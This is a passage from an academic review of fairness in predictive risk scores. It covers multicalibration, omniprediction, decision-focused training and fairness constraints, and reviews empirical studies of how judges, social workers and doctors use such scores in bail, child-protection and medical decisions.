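The last two rows assume that the hospital chooses at random among people with the same score. Model Y has the better AUROC, but a hospital with ten places for this group would reach fewer than half as many cases with it as with the other model. Lazar and Stone's principle would normally favour the model that works better for the disadvantaged group, but here the developers can't tell which one that is until they know roughly how many places there will be. If both ten and fifty places are realistic, testing the range will show the developers that they have to choose between the models, but they will need some other basis for choosing.

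Rationing plans from the COVID-19 pandemic show why a single comparison between groups isn't enough. Many American plans sorted patients into priority tiers. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* explains that a hospital could treat only the top tier in a severe shortage, but would turn away only the bottom tier in a mild one. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* found that, among 498 adults in intensive care, the proportion of Black patients in the bottom tier was nearly twice that of other patients. This disparity would do the most harm in a mild shortage, when only the bottom tier goes without treatment. Predicting the effect of a severe shortage would require comparing the proportions in the top tier. Results can also differ between hospitals. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis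 Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no association between race and priority score at two American hospitals.

A range test can't show whether the distribution of places is just. In the clinic example, group B gets less than its share of places at every threshold between 0.5 and 0.8, but the model already gives everyone their true risk. By Lazar and Stone's principle, its developers have nothing to correct. A patient in group B who objects to the group getting a tenth of the places has to take that up with the people who decided to rank by risk, or with whoever decided that 400 places were enough.

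## One model for every decision, or a model trained for one

Developers who don't know how a court or hospital will use their model might still want it to support good decisions under any policy. A model that gave everyone their true risk would do this, because the best action for a person depends only on their risk and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. But nobody can learn every true risk from a limited set of records, so some researchers have looked for a weaker property that is achievable and still good enough. Others instead train a model for one particular decision.

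### Calibration on many groups at once

Evaluators usually check calibration for a few groups, such as men and women. Multicalibration requires it for a large collection of overlapping groups, which might include women, people under 25, and women under 25 with irregular incomes. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced the idea in 2018. For every group S in the collection and every score r,

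P(Y = 1 | R = r, person in S) ≈ r

An algorithm can turn an ordinary score into a multicalibrated one. It looks for a group and a range of scores where the average score is wrong, shifts those people's scores by the size of the error, and repeats until it finds no error larger than a chosen tolerance.

Models X and Y, the two calibrated models for the same 100 patients, can illustrate the algorithm. Model X picks out ten patients, and model Y gives 50 patients a score of 0.4 and the rest 0. Suppose X's ten patients are all among Y's 50. The algorithm starts with Y's scores and checks X's ten patients as a group. Nine of the ten become ill, so it raises their scores from 0.4 to 0.9. Of the other 40 patients with a score of 0.4, 11 become ill, so it lowers their scores to 0.275.

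| | Model X | Model Y | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reached with 10 places | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Cases reached with 50 places | 14 | 20 | 20 |

The corrected model matches the better of the two for either number of places.

The algorithm must eventually stop because each correction makes the scores more accurate. If a share m of the population has scores that are wrong by g on average, shifting those scores by g to correct them lowers the mean squared error by m × g². Suppose the algorithm corrects only average errors of at least 0.05 that affect at least 1% of the population. Each correction then lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.000025. A model that starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, so it needs at most 10,000 corrections.

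Finding the errors is harder. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 59,049 possible groups, because a group can require, exclude or ignore each trait. Developers therefore use a second learning algorithm to search for groups with wrong scores. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) shows that this algorithm can be quite weak. It only has to do slightly better than guessing whenever something in the collection predicts the outcome reasonably well.

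The scores from the bank that looks at neighbourhood alone would also fail multicalibration, but only if the collection includes income groups. Those scores are too high for applicants with steady incomes and too low for the rest.

### One score for many loss functions

A loss function ℓ(y, a) gives the harm done by action a when a person's outcome is y. For bail, a is 1 for detention and 0 for release. A release that ends in a new crime might cost 1, and a needless detention k. If a person's score r is right, the best action is

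a_ℓ(r) = the a that minimizes r × ℓ(1, a) + (1 − r) × ℓ(0, a)

For bail, this is the familiar rule of detaining people whose risk is above k/(k + 1). The rule needs only the person's score and the loss function, so applying it takes much less computation than training a new model, as *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) points out.

Gopalan and colleagues call a score an omnipredictor if a simple rule of this kind does nearly as well, for every loss function in a large family, as the best model in a comparison class C, even when that model is chosen for the particular loss function. If x is a person's data and c is a model in C that maps data directly to actions, then

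E[ℓ(Y, a_ℓ(R))] ≤ min E[ℓ(Y, c(x))] + δ

where the minimum is over all the models in C. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a score that is multicalibrated for C to within a tolerance α is an omnipredictor with δ = 2αB, apart from a small extra term for some loss functions. B is the most the loss can change when the action changes by 1. The loss function must also be convex, which means that an action halfway between two others never costs more than the average of the two.

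*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) divides the reasoning into two steps, which are easiest to follow for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose there is a simulated population in which each person has the outcome with a probability exactly equal to their score. No other rule can beat a_ℓ in that population. Because the real scores are calibrated, a_ℓ causes the same average loss among real people as among simulated ones. A rival rule might detain everyone under 25 with two prior arrests. If the scores are right on average for the people it would detain, and for those it would release, it also causes the same average loss in both populations, so it can't beat a_ℓ among real people either.

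Ordinary training doesn't provide this guarantee. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, a person's true risk is u/(u + v), where u and v are two measurements. A court with a threshold of 0.5 should detain people whose u exceeds v, while a court with a threshold of 0.75 should detain only those whose u exceeds three times v. A linear model gives u and v fixed weights, so it can't rank people correctly for both courts. Recalibrating it doesn't help, because the order is wrong. An omnipredictor built from the same measurements comes close to the best result for both.

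*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers the easier task of recalibrating a score without changing how it ranks people. An old algorithm does this by merging neighbouring scores whenever the people with the higher score have the outcome less often. The paper shows that the recalibrated score is an omnipredictor compared with other recalibrations that keep the order. But this method couldn't repair the linear model or give the bank any information about its applicants' incomes.

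The guarantee for multicalibrated scores has limits too. Suppose people have three yes-or-no traits, every combination is equally common, and the outcome occurs exactly when the number of traits is even. A score of 0.5 for everyone is then perfectly multicalibrated for all weighted sums of the traits, but any decision based on it is wrong half the time. A rule that predicts the outcome for people with at least two traits is wrong only a quarter of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule because the rule applies a threshold to a weighted sum, and the class contains only the sums. To be sure that decisions based on the score do as well as such rules, developers have to include the rules in the class.

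The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. Suppose k is 10, so B is 10, and the scores are multicalibrated to within 0.001. Over the whole population, the average loss is at most 0.02 above that of the best model in the class. A similar theorem applies within each group, provided the collection includes combinations of that group with the comparison models. But for a group that makes up 5% of the population, the bound is 40 times as large, or 0.8. The actual excess loss may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

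Matching the best model in a class also doesn't help much if every model in the class predicts poorly, as may be the case for a group with sparse medical records. The theorem applies only to people whose decision rule matches how bad they consider each kind of error. A court that thinks a needless detention is ten times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime, but still detains everyone with a score above 0.5, gets no guarantee.

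### Adding a fairness constraint later

A rule based only on one patient's score can't keep a clinic within its 400 places, because whether a patient with a score of 0.7 gets a place depends on everyone else's scores. Requiring equal true positive rates creates the same problem. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) extends omniprediction to such cases. The institution again finds the best policy for the simulated population, this time subject to its constraints, and applies that policy to the real people.

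For example, the clinic can estimate a group's true positive rate before it knows any outcomes. It adds up the scores of the members it would treat and divides by the sum of all the scores in the group. It can then adjust the thresholds until the groups' estimated rates match. The clinic can handle limits on the number of places, equal selection rates and equalized odds within the same framework, and can choose among them after the model is trained.

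The groups must be known during training. For the most common loss functions and constraints, the scores must be calibrated within each group, and their errors within each group must be unrelated to the comparison models' actions. More complicated losses and constraints need stronger conditions, such as full multicalibration within each group. If a regulator later asks the clinic to equalize treatment between smokers and non-smokers, the estimated rates may be wrong if nobody has checked the scores within those groups.

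The method also doesn't test whether the institution's aims are decent. Hu and colleagues describe a loss function that penalizes a bank whenever a member of a protected group gets a loan and repays it. If the bank must give that group a certain number of loans, it minimizes this loss by choosing the members most likely to default. Those choices satisfy equal selection rates but harm the people the constraint was meant to help. Hu and colleagues show that more natural loss functions can lead the bank to prefer the safer applicants within each group, but someone still has to choose such a function.

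### The best available trade-offs

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study which decision rules are best when an institution cares about both its own goals and a measure of fairness between groups. They consider every rule based on the available data, however developers might build it. For a wide range of fairness measures, they prove that the best trade-offs always come from applying a group-specific threshold to each person's true risk. This supports using a general-purpose model, because an institution that knew true risks and group membership could achieve any of these trade-offs by moving thresholds. But the proof covers one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, which combines two.

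Some of the best rules select people *below* a threshold. Wilms and Heitz's example could describe a treatment that saves ill patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. The institution gains 1 from treating an ill patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness requirement it treats everyone whose risk is above 1/3. A treated patient gains 1 if ill and loses 1 if healthy. The fairness measure is the difference in average benefit between the two groups.

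As the institution narrows this difference, it reaches a rule that treats everyone in one group and only people with a risk above 0.42 in the other. To narrow it further with the least loss to itself, it refuses treatment to the members of the first group who are most likely to be ill. This makes the groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off. Few people would call that fair to the patients it turns away, though it is the best way to satisfy the chosen measure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

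Building fairness into a model's training can still amount to using a separate threshold for each group. Wilms and Heitz compared their approach, a plain logistic regression with explicit group thresholds, with an algorithm trained to balance accuracy against differences in selection rates, using American census data on income. The algorithm had no access to people's group, but it learned to treat the groups as if each had its own threshold, presumably because other features were correlated with group. It was also less accurate than the logistic regression, even when both methods were set to maximize accuracy alone. An institution that thinks separate thresholds are wrong or illegal may therefore be using something close to them without knowing it.

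### Training a model on the quality of the decision

Developers usually train a model to predict accurately and then feed its predictions into a decision rule. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model on the quality of the resulting decisions. During training, the algorithm computes the decision that follows from the current predictions, compares it with the best decision given the true outcomes, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference, so it doesn't penalize errors that leave the decision unchanged.

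Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, add fairness to both the predictions and the decisions. Their model predicts how much each patient would benefit from a unit of care, and an optimization program then divides a budget among the patients. They train the model to minimize

regret + μ × prediction error + λ × error disparity

The error disparity measures how much the mean squared error differs between groups, and μ and λ set the importance of the last two terms. Regret measures how much fairness the allocation loses because the predictions are imperfect. If W is the measure of a fair allocation, b the true benefits, b̂ the predicted ones and d(b) the allocation that is best for benefits b, it is

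regret = W(d(b), b) − W(d(b̂), b)

W has a setting for how much weight to give the worst-off. At 2, the main setting in the results, W is minus the sum of 1/u over all patients, where u is the benefit a patient receives. A small gain for a patient who benefits very little then counts for more than the same gain for one who benefits a lot.

Wang and Chen tested this on the records of 48,784 American patients, 11.4% of them Black. They constructed each patient's benefit from the number of chronic illnesses and the medical expenses that care could have avoided. Each budget covered 30% of the total cost. The table gives averages over five training runs, with regret as a share of the best achievable value of W.

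| The model minimizes | Regret, linear model | Regret, larger neural network | Prediction error, larger network | Error disparity, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.193 | 0.139 | 118.9 | 21.2 |
| Regret | 0.229 | 0.129 | 270.3 | 71.0 |
| Regret and error disparity | 0.132 | 0.129 | 144.5 | 27.2 |
| Regret and prediction error | 0.130 | 0.129 | 129.5 | 27.3 |
| All three | 0.131 | 0.130 | 126.8 | 25.3 |

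Training on regret helped most when the model was simple. Compared with ordinary training, the best method that included regret lowered it by about a third for the linear model, but by only 7% for the larger network. This fits earlier theory, which Wang and Chen cite, that ordinary training leads to better decisions when the model can represent the true pattern and has enough data. A model that can't avoid errors gains more from training that accounts for how those errors affect decisions.

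The network trained only on regret made good decisions but predicted benefits poorly. Its prediction error was 270.3, higher than the 249.3 from predicting the same average benefit for every patient. One reason is that doubling every predicted benefit would leave this allocation unchanged, so training on regret alone does not correct the overall level of the predictions. A doctor who read one of them as an estimate of a patient's benefit could be badly misled.

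The results are weaker evidence about fairness between groups. At a setting of 2, Wang and Chen's group-based version of W is identical to one that ignores groups, so the lower regret means a fairer division among individual patients, not specifically between Black patients and others. Group membership affects W at the other settings they tried, 0.5 and 1.5, but the advantage in regret disappeared at those settings.

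Their other experiment used invented data, which let them make one group's benefits lower and harder to predict. Here training on regret hardly changed the regret, but including error disparity in the training made the two groups' errors more equal. When the imbalance between the groups was large, including error disparity cut that disparity from 0.311 to 0.174 in ordinary training and from 0.393 to 0.132 in training on regret.

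### Constraints that hold only for the predictions

An institution that imposes a fairness constraint before it knows the outcomes has to apply it to predictions. *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) studies how well such a constraint holds once the true outcomes are known.

Suppose two people from different groups share one unit of aid, and a model predicts that a full unit would be worth 2 to the first person and 1 to the second. The institution equalizes their predicted benefits at 2/3 each by giving the first person a third of the aid and the second two thirds. If a full unit is really worth 1.5 to the second person, that person receives a benefit of 1 while the first still receives 2/3, and the institution could not detect this difference from the predictions.

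Osei tested this on American census data with a model that predicted income. An unconstrained allocation produced a disparity in true income between the groups. Equalizing the groups on predicted income removed about two thirds of that disparity, leaving 34% of it in California and 36% in Texas. In simulations, the remaining gap grew as prediction error increased, then levelled off. Including more people in the allocation made the gap less variable but did not reduce its average size.

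These results do not contradict Hu and colleagues, because the simulated predictions are not calibrated within groups, as Hu and colleagues require them to be. Osei made the predictions by adding random noise to the true outcomes, which average 2.0 in one group and 1.4 in the other. When the noise varies as much as the outcomes do within each group, people with a prediction of 2.4 have a true average of 2.2 in the first group and 1.9 in the second. If the predictions were calibrated within groups, each group's true benefit would match its predicted benefit on average, and the gap would shrink towards zero as the number of people grew. An institution that plans to impose a fairness constraint therefore has reason to check calibration by group even before it chooses the constraint.

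### When the policy changes after training

A hospital that expected to have ten places and trained a model for that number might get model X. If it later opened fifty places, it would reach 14 of the 20 patients who become ill using model X, and all 20 using the corrected model. The hospital could train a new model, but it would need the old data, time and people with the right skills, and the threshold might have moved again by the time they finished.

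The method that Simon De Vos and colleagues propose in *Decision-centric fairness* allows for some movement. It aims for equal selection rates, and trains a model to predict well while making the groups' scores similar near the top, where the threshold might fall. Its training objective is

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × difference between the groups' top scores

where λ sets how much the difference matters. De Vos and colleagues tested it on two data sets about customers who might leave a company and one about income. It generally gave better trade-offs than making the scores similar everywhere. In the data set where they varied the bias, its advantage was greatest when they had added a lot of bias and the threshold was high.

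A company using this method can raise or lower its threshold within the planned range without retraining. But if it trained for thresholds of 0.7 and above and then dropped to 0.5, it would start selecting people from a score range where nobody had tried to make the groups similar. It would also have to retrain if it decided that equal true positive rates mattered more than equal selection rates. And when base rates differ, equal selection rates at every threshold are incompatible with calibration by group, so a later user can't treat the scores as risks.

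With a multicalibrated score, the hospital can change its threshold, its number of places or its fairness constraint and work out a new policy from the scores it already has. It needs to retrain the model only if the new policy involves something the developers did not plan for, such as a new group or a different outcome. The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble those in the training data, which may no longer be true if the hospital's decisions change who becomes ill.

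Training for one decision makes more sense when the policy is stable and the model has to be simple, like a points score that doctors add up at the bedside. Wang and Chen's results suggest that developers should still include prediction error in the objective. In the larger network, training on all three terms kept regret at 0.130 and cut prediction error from 270.3 to 126.8, not far above the 118.9 from ordinary training. The hospital could then still use the model if its plans changed, though without the guarantee that multicalibration provides.

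A model trained to produce a fair allocation has one view of fairness built into its predictions, which a later user may mistake for neutral estimates. Lazar and Stone raise a similar worry. A hospital that uses a multicalibrated score instead has to choose its fairness constraint separately, so patients can object to the constraint without disputing the model.

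## People who decide with the score in front of them

Petersen and colleagues favor judging the model separately partly because there is often no formal decision rule to examine. But a judge who reads a risk score alongside a police report still has a regular practice of releasing some defendants and detaining others. Researchers have to observe that practice because it isn't written down.

A judge reads the score, weighs it against the rest of the file, and follows or overrides any recommendation that comes with it. Judges can take each of these steps differently for different groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all score 0.4 on a calibrated model, and the court's guidelines recommend release below 0.5. If judges override the recommendation for 30 of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones, twice as many Black defendants as white ones stay in jail. Facts that the model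 lacked might justify the overrides, or the judges might be prejudiced. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would miss the disparity.

### Following and overriding

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran experiments in which online workers read short profiles of defendants and predicted what each defendant would do. Workers who saw an algorithm's prediction still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. Seeing the predictions also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

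Knowing when to defer to an algorithm is hard. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports a similar experiment, in which people estimated risk in steps of ten percentage points. When participants always received the algorithm's prediction, it was more accurate than their own first estimate in 42% of cases. Their estimate was at least as accurate in the rest, so neither always deferring to the prediction nor always ignoring it would have been a reliable rule.

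Online workers have little at stake, so evidence from real courts matters more. Alex Albright studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the default more often, which would have widened the statewide gap between Black and white defendants even if each judge had treated them alike. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as evidence that risk scores can make judges more lenient. The two findings are compatible because a policy can help defendants in general while helping white defendants more.

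Overrides can also narrow a gap. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score when they decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the screeners' decisions and would have been 20 under the tool alone. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the screeners narrowed the gap by overriding the tool's mistakes, which added to their work even though the tool was meant to help them.

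The figure for the tool alone depends on an assumed rule for turning scores into investigations. A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, since it could mean leaving some children in danger. Still, overriding seems to have widened a racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed one in Pennsylvania, and nobody could have predicted that difference by testing the two models' scores.

### Trials with judges

Field studies like these can't easily separate the effect of a score from everything else that changed when a court or agency adopted it. A series of trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) avoids this problem by randomizing whether the judge sees the PSA's results. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest on six-point scales, and it flags some defendants as at risk of committing violence. Each jurisdiction has its own formula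 for turning the ratings into a recommendation.

The first trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative evidence that the PSA helped the judge avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for women at every risk level, while encouraging stricter decisions for men with high ratings. The PSA does not use a defendant's sex, so if the pattern is real, it came from how the judge responded to the score.

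In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) later asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the PSA. They counted it as a mistake to require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or to release someone who would have gotten into trouble. The judge made mistakes at the same rate with and without the PSA. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide without them, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail needlessly on more people.

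Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse than the judge. That result doesn't show how well a judge would do when given a language model's estimate, and language models have improved a lot since 2024.

The newest results come from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges made their decisions from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained nearly everything the judges had seen. The next table compares the two trials, with percentages calculated from the published counts and shares.

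| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends against release without bail | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge requires cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Judge departs from the recommendation | 30% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

In both places, showing judges the PSA made about six more decisions in every hundred match its recommendation. But the effects on defendants differed, because the Dane County judge was more lenient than the PSA and the Utah judges were much harsher. Cash bail became less common in Utah and stayed about as common in Dane County. The PSA's effect on defendants therefore depends on how harsh the judges already were.

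It is also unclear whether the change in Utah was an improvement. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but Imai and colleagues point out that a judge also needs to know what bail would change. Bail might keep one defendant from reoffending but make no difference to another with the same risk, or even make things worse by causing them to lose a job. Imai and colleagues therefore compare decisions made with and without the PSA under many assumptions about how bad bail, a new arrest and a needless restriction are. The worse they assume cash bail to be, the more often the decisions made with the PSA are better. Under other assumptions, the judges do better without it or the data are inconclusive.

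Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence about when this makes decisions better or worse. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers could see which employment programme an algorithm predicted would suit each jobseeker, but largely ignored the prediction. Even a serious bias in a score would have little effect on decisions if nobody used the score.

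### A trial in child protection

A trial in child protection found larger benefits. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and the teams could see a risk score for some families but not for others. The score, from 1 to 20, ranked children by their predicted probability of entering foster care within two years. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and didn't use the new allegation, which the team heard before looking at the score.

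Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have become better at recognizing which children were in danger, perhaps because the score saved them the work of piecing together a family's history. With the score, they were more likely to mention in their notes who had custody and what had recently changed.

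This would have been hard to foresee from the model. Its AUROC was 0.76, but the benefit didn't come from investigating the children it ranked highest. Calibration also probably mattered less than one would expect, because the teams appear to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20, although the screen showed each child's probability of going into foster care in a corner. A score of 15 meant a probability of 14%, and a 20 meant 48%. The workers knew the scale was uneven, but an evaluator who checked the probabilities would have been checking figures the teams hardly discussed.

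The results on race are promising but tentative. Among children with below-median scores, teams that couldn't see the score investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. When teams could see the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but this could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a statistical software command.

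Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. That rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without the score. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when workers had the score than they would have been under the rule, though some of these differences are imprecisely estimated. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding in Pennsylvania, and the study adds a randomized comparison with workers who had no score.

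### Hiding group membership from a biased user

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) prove in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that when a biased person makes the decision, a model that ignores group membership can lead to larger gaps between groups than one that uses it.

Suppose a loan officer grades applicants from 0 to 100 on how reliably they will repay. Some applicants are alike on paper but belong to two groups, A and B. She believes group A's average is δ points higher than group B's, but the true difference is Δ. The model's training data contain n such people, half from each group, whose results vary around their group's average with variance σ². Before she sees a prediction, her uncertainty about each group's average has variance τ². The model's prediction is either one average for everyone or the average for the applicant's own group.

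The joint average can correct her view of applicants in general, but it tells her nothing about the difference between the groups, so her grades still differ by δ. If she sees separate averages, her grades differ on average by

(σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

This is a weighted average of her belief and the true value, and it moves towards the true value as the training data grow. Suppose she thinks the difference is 20 points when it is really 5, with n = 100, σ = 20 and τ = 10.

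| Difference between the groups' grades | Joint average | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| A computer uses the prediction directly | 0 | 5 |
| The loan officer uses the prediction | 20 | 6.1 |

Leaving group membership out of the score removes the difference between groups when a computer decides, but when an officer decides, it leaves all of her prejudice in place. With enough training data, using a separate average for each group also makes her grades more accurate, so she doesn't have to give up accuracy to narrow the gap.

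The result depends on the user overestimating the difference between the groups. If an officer initially believed the groups were identical, seeing separate averages would raise the gap from 0 to 4.6. The user also has to be willing to learn, because a prediction can't change a false belief she is certain of.

The theorem is a good argument against judging a model by whether it uses group membership, but a weaker one against checking calibration by group. When the groups differ, only the separate averages would pass such a check. They also lead to the smaller gap when the user exaggerates the difference.

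Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 people, who guessed how well others had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for similar people. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's own sex. The women had done slightly better on the test. Participants who saw combined averages rated men higher overall, while those who saw separate averages rated the sexes about equally.

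These preliminary results support the theorem less directly than they seem to. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women of the same age and education, participants rated the sexes about equally when given combined averages, and rated women higher when given separate ones. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to test performance for each sex, but they weren't prejudiced against women with similar profiles. The theorem concerns gaps between people who are otherwise alike, and the information about sex widened that gap, though it brought the ratings closer to the women's true results.

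### Equal coverage and unequal help

Some models express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%, which is called the coverage. The sets are larger when the model is less sure. Many researchers have treated equal coverage across groups as the standard of fairness. Like calibration by group, this standard concerns the model alone and requires a statistical guarantee to hold equally well for every group.

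Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested what happens when people use prediction sets. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: recognizing someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, working out an occupation from a short biography, and identifying the emotion in an actor's voice. Each participant answered 50 questions, either without help or with one of three kinds of prediction set. One kind had 90% coverage overall, and another had 90% coverage in each group. They grouped the people in the photographs by age, and those in the biographies and recordings by sex.

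| | Photographs | Biographies | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap, overall standard | 11.4 points | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Coverage gap, equal coverage | 2.6 points | 0.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Gap in average set size, overall standard | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gap in average set size, equal coverage | 3.16 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Unevenness of help, overall standard | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
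| Unevenness of help, equal coverage | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.28 |

The last two rows compare the group the sets helped most with the group they helped least, based on how much the sets improved participants' odds of answering correctly. A value of 1 means the sets helped both groups equally. In all three tasks, the sets with equal coverage helped the groups less equally. On photographs of older people, participants did slightly worse with these sets than with no help, though that result could be due to chance.

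The likely reason is that if one group is harder for the model to classify, the sets for that group can reach 90% coverage only by including more answers. A set of six occupations narrows the choice much less than a set of two. So the group the model already handled badly gets sets that reach 90% coverage but are of little use.

Several of the results for individual groups weren't statistically significant, and naming an occupation is very different from deciding on bail. For a yes-or-no outcome, the only set with more than one answer is "yes or no", so a court with equal coverage across groups might get that set far more often for one group than for another. A judge who took it as a reason for caution might then detain more people in the first group.

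Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally large across groups instead of equalizing coverage. Set size is also a property of the model, so an evaluator can measure it without watching anyone use the sets. Their experiment therefore does not rule out evaluating the model separately from the decisions made with it. But an evaluator could not have chosen between equal coverage and equal size by thinking about the model alone, because the reason to prefer equal size is that people do better with small sets.

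### When a calibrated score misleads a sensible user

Petersen and colleagues' standard of equal epistemic value assumes that a well-calibrated score helps its user learn true risks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even a perfectly calibrated score can fail to help a sensible user do this. They count users as sensible if they never become less willing to act when the score rises and their own confidence rises or stays the same.

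In an invented example, a doctor sees 200 patients and has a calibrated risk score for each. She should treat a patient if the chance of illness is above 0.5. She worries about everyone whose records look bad, and also about anyone who looks unwell at the bedside, although the model has no data on how patients look.

| | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor not worried | 80 patients, 8 ill | None |
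| Doctor worried | 20 patients, 12 ill | 100 patients, 40 ill |

Among patients with a given score, the share who are ill equals the score. The doctor's worry is also informative, since 43% of the patients she worries about are ill, compared with 10% of the rest. She would make the fewest mistakes, 56, by treating only the 20 patients who worry her and have a score of 0.2, because 60% of them are ill. But it would seem absurd to treat them and not the patients who worry her just as much and have a higher score. If she treats both groups, she makes 76 mistakes, more than the 60 she would make by treating nobody.

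The clinician and the model partly rely on the same evidence. When she is worried about a patient with a low score, she must have noticed something that isn't in the records. When the score is higher, she may be counting the records twice, once through the score and once through her own worry. Calibration doesn't reveal this, because it compares scores with outcomes and leaves out what she already thinks.

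Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement, human-alignment. Illness should be at least as common in one group of patients as in another if the score and the doctor's confidence that they are ill are both at least as high. Developers can achieve this through multicalibration, by including "patients the doctor is worried about" among the groups in which the scores must be right. In the example, the three sets of patients would get scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the doctor could treat everyone above 0.5. However, someone has to record the doctor's opinion before she sees the score, and another doctor might need different scores.

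Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea in a later study, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), using a card game with 703 participants. Each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing a computer's estimate. Three groups got the same perfectly calibrated estimates. The researchers varied only which cards participants saw, so that participants' own impressions fitted the estimates well or badly.

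When participants first guessed the worse colour, given the whole pile, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often if their impressions fitted the estimates well. So equally good estimates helped some participants more than others. Adjusting the estimates by multicalibration also helped, but only by about two percentage points.

This matters for fairness because a user's own judgement may be better for some groups than for others. A score could be equally well calibrated for men and women, with the same AUROC, and still complement doctors' impressions of men while repeating their mistakes about women. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also cite experiments in which people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones, possibly because people who give advice too little weight do better when it is exaggerated. If a developer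 exaggerated every score for that reason, the scores would fail a calibration check in every group.

### Correcting a model that people already correct for

One model may serve many different users, which is a reason to judge it separately from their decisions. The PSA gives the same ratings to a lenient judge in Wisconsin and harsh ones in Utah. If it overstated one group's risk, every judge who trusted it would make the same mistake, and each would have to discover the problem alone. An evaluator can check for this error before any court adopts the score, whereas the Colorado trial took 17 months and covered only one county.

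The same differences make the results of that check a poor guide to decisions. Suppose a user combines the score with their own estimate, giving the score a weight of w. If the score is wrong by m on average for some group, and the user's own estimate is wrong by h, the combined estimate is wrong by

wm + (1 − w)h

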